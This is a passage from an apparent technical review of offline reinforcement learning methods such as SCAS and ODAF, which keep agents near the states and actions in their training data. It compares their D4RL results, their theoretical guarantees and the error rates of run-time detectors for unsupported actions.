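so an action's frequency in the log still matters, as in the KL-penalized methods.

The practical version can average separate behaviors, as TD3+BC does, because it uses squared distance and a policy with one output. The proof doesn't cover this weakness. The policy also learns to recover only from deviations about as large as the added noise, and the dynamics model has to predict outcomes for states that aren't in the log.

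Mao and colleagues trained SCAS, CQL and TD3+BC on the HalfCheetah medium-expert data and collected 50,000 states visited by each policy. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, almost all of SCAS's states fell within the region of the logged states, while CQL and TD3+BC often went outside it and reached states of very low value. Unlike Lin and colleagues' flagged share, this test covers states the agents reached themselves. However, t-SNE preserves local similarity but can distort larger distances, and the paper doesn't report what percentage of states fell outside the data.

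Mao and colleagues also compared SCAS's value estimates with its actual returns over 1,000 episodes. The two stayed close during training. Without SCAS's penalty, the estimates diverged early. Estimates from two earlier state-correction methods, SDC and OSR, also diverged without the CQL penalty those methods normally use. These results support the claim about accurate values, but they are only indirect evidence that SCAS chose supported actions.

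SCAS used the same hyperparameters for every dataset. Its D4RL scores total 810.1 on twelve running datasets, compared with 718.8 for IQL, and 410.8 on six AntMaze datasets, compared with 392.4. About 93% of its lead over IQL on the running datasets comes from the four Hopper datasets.

To test recovery more directly, Mao and colleagues added noise to the agent's actions for some steps of each episode. SCAS scored higher than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC at every level of disturbance and lost less performance. These results are good evidence that SCAS is robust to disturbed motor commands. Other disturbances, such as a faulty sensor or a heavier cup, could produce states unlike those produced by SCAS's random noise.

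### Constraining the outcome instead of the action

If the main concern is reaching unfamiliar states, a method could permit any action that leads to a familiar one. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations*, propose such a constraint. Their method, ODAF, is based on the condition

$$\operatorname{supp}P(\cdot|s,\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}d^{\pi_\beta}$$

where the left side contains the next states that the policy can reach from $s$, and the right side contains the states that the behavior policy visits. An action can therefore be acceptable even if nobody took it in that state. In practice, ODAF predicts the next state with a dynamics model and measures uncertainty there with an ensemble of critics.

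Jiang and colleagues built a maze dataset to show why this might help. Half of its trajectories take a long detour to the goal, and the other half reach a useful point on a shorter route but earn very little. The average return in the data is 40.7 and the highest is 71.8. ODAF combined the two kinds of trajectory into the shorter route and did much better than CQL, SPOT and OSR. MBRCSL, a method designed for stitching, also succeeded, but it needs many simulated trajectories.

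On fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets, ODAF averaged 87.9, compared with 86.2 for OSR, 80.0 for SVR and 76.9 for SPOT. Its performance also dropped less than that of SVR, OSR and SDC when random data made up 90% of the Hopper and Walker2d data. On AntMaze it averaged 71.9, ahead of OSR at 64.3 and IQL at 63.0. Nearly half of its lead over OSR came from one dataset, large-play, and it didn't have the highest score on any of the three "diverse" datasets.

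Removing the outcome constraint lowered returns considerably on the running tasks, so the constraint helps performance. Whether it identifies safe outcomes is less clear. Jiang and colleagues scored random actions and actions designed to connect similar logged states, and the scores separated the two sets about as well with the learned dynamics model as with the true dynamics. However, random actions are an easy case, and a wrong prediction can make a bad action look safe, as with DOSER.

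ODAF's theoretical guarantee doesn't resolve this. It assumes that, for every permitted policy, the probability of each next state is at most $\epsilon$ times that state's frequency in the data, with $\epsilon<1$. Both distributions sum to 1, so no policy can meet this condition. The error bound also grows without limit as a state-action pair's frequency in the data approaches zero, so it is uninformative for the unseen actions that ODAF is designed to permit.

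*Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise evaluates the quality of unsupported actions instead of rejecting them all, and reports the most benefit on harder tasks. Such methods may improve returns, but they make it harder to say that the agent stays within its data, because they use a model's predictions to extend the range of permitted actions.

### Checking support while the agent runs

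An agent could also use a support score after training. Before each action, a detector would check whether the log covers that action. If it doesn't, the agent could stop, switch to a simple backup controller or ask a person. The experiments above don't test this. Lin and colleagues' method and BCQ use a behavior model while running, but they always take the highest-rated candidate action, even if every candidate is poor.

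These studies therefore report no missed-detection or false-alarm rates for deciding when to stop or hand over control. They were also all run in simulators, so they don't show how well such a score would work on a real robot, in a clinic or in a car.

In DOSER's detection test with the mildest noise, the detector raised false alarms on 0.9% of supported actions and missed 42% of unsupported ones. As a rough illustration, if a robot arm's detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent, false alarms would interrupt 36% of ordinary 50-step episodes. If one action in 1,000 were unsupported, only about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

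A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unsupported actions. To interrupt only 1% of ordinary episodes, the detector could flag at most about 0.02% of ordinary actions. Estimating that threshold reliably would take tens of thousands of logged actions, and more if neighboring actions in an episode resemble each other.

An action score alone would also miss the arm that drifts to the right, since every move looks normal. A run-time check would need a separate score for the state, and it would have to raise the alarm early enough for the backup controller to bring the arm back.
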